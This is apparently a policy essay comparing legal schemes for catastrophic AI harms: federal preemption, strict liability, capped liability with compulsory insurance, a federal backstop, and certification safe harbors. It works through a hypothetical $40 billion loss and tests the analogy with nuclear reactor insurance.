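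The FRONTIER Act would begin to preempt state law when enacted, but developers would have another year to publish their safety plans, and the first verifier reports could come later still. California might therefore lose the power to enforce a duty that is already in force before any federal duty replaced it. The bill bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" obligations, and a court would have to decide whether that word covers a law passed in 2025. There was a similar gap in the regulation of interstate railroad rates for a few months before the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887.

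The Senate draft is the only one of the three that reportedly includes a general duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks among Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Under the draft, the government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

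The effect of a federal duty of care would depend heavily on who could enforce it. If the government alone could enforce it and the law also displaced state negligence suits, victims would be worse off than they are now.

### Should there be one national rule?

A developer releases the same model in every state at once, so a single legislature can end up setting the rules for the whole country. Companies already face different state deadlines for reporting the same incident, and many will probably build their procedures around New York's shorter deadline, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Only the federal government can test a model against classified information about weapons. A state that blocked a model could not keep its residents from reaching it through a server elsewhere.

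These are good reasons for a federal law, but the burden of existing state laws is easy to exaggerate. Illinois largely copied California and New York, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the usual deadline in all three. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the June draft turns a floor for state laws into a ceiling. His objection is serious because nobody yet knows which rules work. Congress could answer much of it by letting state laws lapse only after the federal duties take effect, and by keeping the June draft's three-year limit, which the FRONTIER Act dropped.

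The wording of a preemption clause also determines which liability laws states could still pass. A state law that made developers pay for catastrophes would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, which displaces only rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. The same law might not survive the June draft, because a developer could argue that it specifically regulates how companies develop models.

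### Proposals to change who pays

Courts already hold people who carry on unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, liable for the harm they cause however careful they were. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would extend this strict liability to frontier developers. It would apply when a model did any of the following:

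- killed at least 100 people, or substantially injured 500, within a year
- significantly disrupted critical infrastructure
- did more than $1 billion of property damage within a year

Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted unexpectedly. If one company built a model and another modified it, victims could collect full damages from either, and the two companies would divide the cost afterwards. Contract terms that required victims to go to arbitration would be void. Data center operators, business customers and users would not be liable under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them. The bill would not cap damages or require developers to carry insurance.

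Trout also favors strict liability but would cap it, require insurance, and make it exclusive, so that victims of a "Critical AI Occurrence" could sue only the developer. With only one defendant, insurers would not have to set money aside for the same accident under several companies' policies. Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could pay on its own, so that a capped company would still owe more than an uncapped one could pay. Above roughly $200 billion, Trout expects a higher cap to reduce companies' activity without making them more careful.

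Trout's other argument for compulsory insurance is that the fastest-moving companies probably underestimate the danger most. An annual premium makes them pay for a risk they would otherwise ignore.

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop now but wait for better data on losses before using it. The version it cites, from a July 2026 report by insurers and AI researchers, starts with about $500 million of private cover for each developer. An industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars would come next, and the federal government would cover losses beyond that. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover today, which is less than the first layer requires.

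CSIS's description of the Price-Anderson Act is out of date. The federal layer of coverage for large reactors ended in 1982, and Congress has promised only to consider what to do about losses above the cap. CSIS makes a stronger case that the law must define in advance which events count. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drugmaker Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether a $1.4 billion loss fell under an exclusion for acts of war. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was to hear the case.

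Another approach rewards safety with protection from lawsuits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that chose to join and passed would not be liable when a customer misused its model to harm others. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would still be liable for accidents during its own use of a model. If the commission revoked a private body's license, every company that body had certified would lose its protection, which would give companies a reason to avoid lax bodies.

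Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owner does not pay when a caller commits fraud. People can use intelligence for nearly anything, so a developer liable for all misuse would in effect insure much of what its customers did. Judges and juries without technical knowledge would also write the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. About half of what defendants pay in American injury suits goes to lawyers and other costs, compared with roughly 15 percent in the federal program for vaccine injuries.

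The point about legal costs is good, but the telephone comparison is weak for the most dangerous requests. Unlike a phone company, a developer can train its product to refuse to help build a weapon and, if it runs the model on its own servers, watch for people trying to get around the refusal. Ball's own list of what developers should do includes both measures. The comparison fits better once a developer has done both well, which certification is supposed to establish.

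The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose objection CSIS discusses, doubts that it would, because companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that rating agencies had no public supervisor, while states would license the verifiers and bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, paid for the CSIS report, and Ball was a fellow there when the framework came out.

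In June 2026 Connecticut authorized a pilot program, starting in July 2027, in which up to five licensed verifiers will check AI systems whose owners volunteer. Passing will count in the owner's favor if someone sues. An Ohio bill that was still in committee in August would give verified companies much stronger protection. A victim could overcome it only with clear and convincing evidence that the company engaged in intentional misconduct, lied to the verifier, or hid dangers discovered later.

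### The $40 billion loss under each scheme

In the imagined attack on hospitals and water utilities, lost income made up $36 billion of the $40 billion loss, and the developer could pay at most $15 billion. The example assumes that $500 million of the $15 billion was insurance and that each new law lets victims claim lost income.

For Trout's scheme, the table assumes that both the cap and the compulsory insurance are $20 billion, more than the developer could pay on its own. For the backstop, it assumes a $20 billion pool shared equally by ten developers, with Congress paying the rest.

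| Who bears the loss | Strict liability without a cap | Capped liability with compulsory insurance | Layered federal backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $14.5 billion | Nothing beyond its premiums | $2 billion |
| Its insurers | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Other developers | Nothing | Nothing | $18 billion |
| Taxpayers | Nothing | Nothing | $19.5 billion |
| Victims | $25 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |

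Victims collect more under the cap because the insurer has $20 billion to pay them, while a bankrupt developer has only $15 billion. The gap would widen if suits without a cap took years and legal costs consumed half the money. But the developer loses everything it has without a cap, and with one it only pays higher premiums afterwards. Trout's scheme therefore relies on insurers to make the developer careful.

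The backstop compensates victims best, but at the highest cost to taxpayers. It covers only what someone legally owes. If a court found under ordinary negligence law that the developer had been careful enough, none of the three layers would pay anything. To compensate victims in such cases, a backstop would need to be combined with a strict liability rule, which CSIS does not propose.

Whether the law covers lost income matters more than which of these designs it adopts. If the law excluded lost income, victims would bear at least $36 billion under all three schemes, leaving at most $4 billion for insurers, the pool and taxpayers to cover. The Future of Life Institute's bill covers all harm from a qualifying event but does not mention lost income, so courts might apply the usual rule that excludes most of it.

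Under Ball's plan, a certified developer that had not been grossly negligent would owe nothing, and victims would bear the whole $40 billion in losses. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. With that limit, ordinary negligence law would probably apply to the attack.

### Does the nuclear model fit AI?

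*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Critics had objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which involve central control, physical limits and distinct catastrophic events that AI lacks. The paper responds that its comparison is with power plants. This helps answer objections to an arms-race comparison, but a power plant meltdown is also a distinct event in a known place, and an AI accident may not be.

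Nobody knows how often serious AI accidents will happen, but insurers sold $60 million of cover for nuclear reactors in 1957 under the same uncertainty. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government study estimated once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate was much closer. For a $20 billion policy, those two rates would mean fair premiums of $50 million and $1 million a year, so an insurer that wrongly relied on the lower rate could collect a fiftieth of the premiums it needed.

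One accurate estimate about reactors is encouraging but weak evidence about AI. Trout argues that AI is easier to study because testers can attack a live model cheaply, which nobody could do to a reactor. Such tests show what a model can do, but they are less informative about how many criminals will try to misuse it. Models also change every few months, so last year's losses may be a poor guide to future losses. Trout's better reply is that even crude premiums help. A premium based only on a company's size and how widely people use its models rises as the company takes more risk, even though it ignores how careful the company is.

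A radiation leak has an identifiable source, but a cyberattack may involve models from two companies and a third, freely downloadable model that keeps no records. The shared liability proposed by the Future of Life Institute covers only companies that built on one another's models, so it would not help a victim who could not tell which of two unrelated models the attacker used. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". An industry pool could avoid part of this problem by paying whenever any member's model contributed, without determining which one. Victims would still have to show that AI made a difference to the attack, and they would get nothing if the attacker used only an open model from a company outside the pool.

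Losses may also arrive all at once. An insurer can cover thousands of car crashes because they rarely happen on the same day, but one fault in a popular model could hit thousands of businesses at the same time. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that an executive at the insurance broker Aon thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. The $40 billion attack would cause a loss at least 80 times as large.

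The nuclear pool also spreads its cost over 95 reactors, with up to about $166 million owed for each. If five AI developers had to raise the same $15.8 billion, each would owe about $3.2 billion, possibly just as a disaster was driving away their customers and investors. Utilities mostly sold power in separate territories, so they lost little by letting other utilities' engineers inspect their plants. AI companies compete directly, so they would worry about revealing secrets in such inspections.

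Trout proposes a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the developers would own together and that would employ its own inspectors. Federal law exempts insurance from much of antitrust law, so the companies could cooperate in this way. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through subsidiaries and may see little reason to join. If the industry does not set up a mutual, Trout suggests that the government consider making insurance compulsory and forcing insurers to provide it jointly.

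Insurers may also put more effort into avoiding blame than into preventing harm. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, for fear of creating evidence of negligence. Strict liability removes much of the reason to do this, since victims no longer have to prove negligence. Trout attributes a 50 percent fall in injury rates between 1926 and 1945 to better technology and a similar rule for workplace accidents, though other changes in American industry probably contributed.

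The largest difference is in public inspection. Nuclear insurers work alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors, whereas the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test a model only if its developer agrees. Trout expects insurers' inspections to add to public supervision, not replace it, so a scheme that copied only the insurance would lack the inspectors who do most of the monitoring.

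The FRONTIER Act would supply some of it through licensed verifiers, but it would protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, and would lose if the verifier had followed the rules. In the hospital attack, a verifier that had carelessly missed the danger would owe nothing for the ruined equipment or the lost income. It would risk its license, but not the $20 billion that an insurer could lose by making the same mistake.

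Some protection may be justified, because few firms would check a model if one mistake could bankrupt them. Congress could cap a careless verifier's liability at, for example, ten times its fee and require it to carry insurance for that amount. A verifier that charged $5 million would then risk up to $50 million on each client, which is far less than a $40 billion loss but enough to make it check more carefully.
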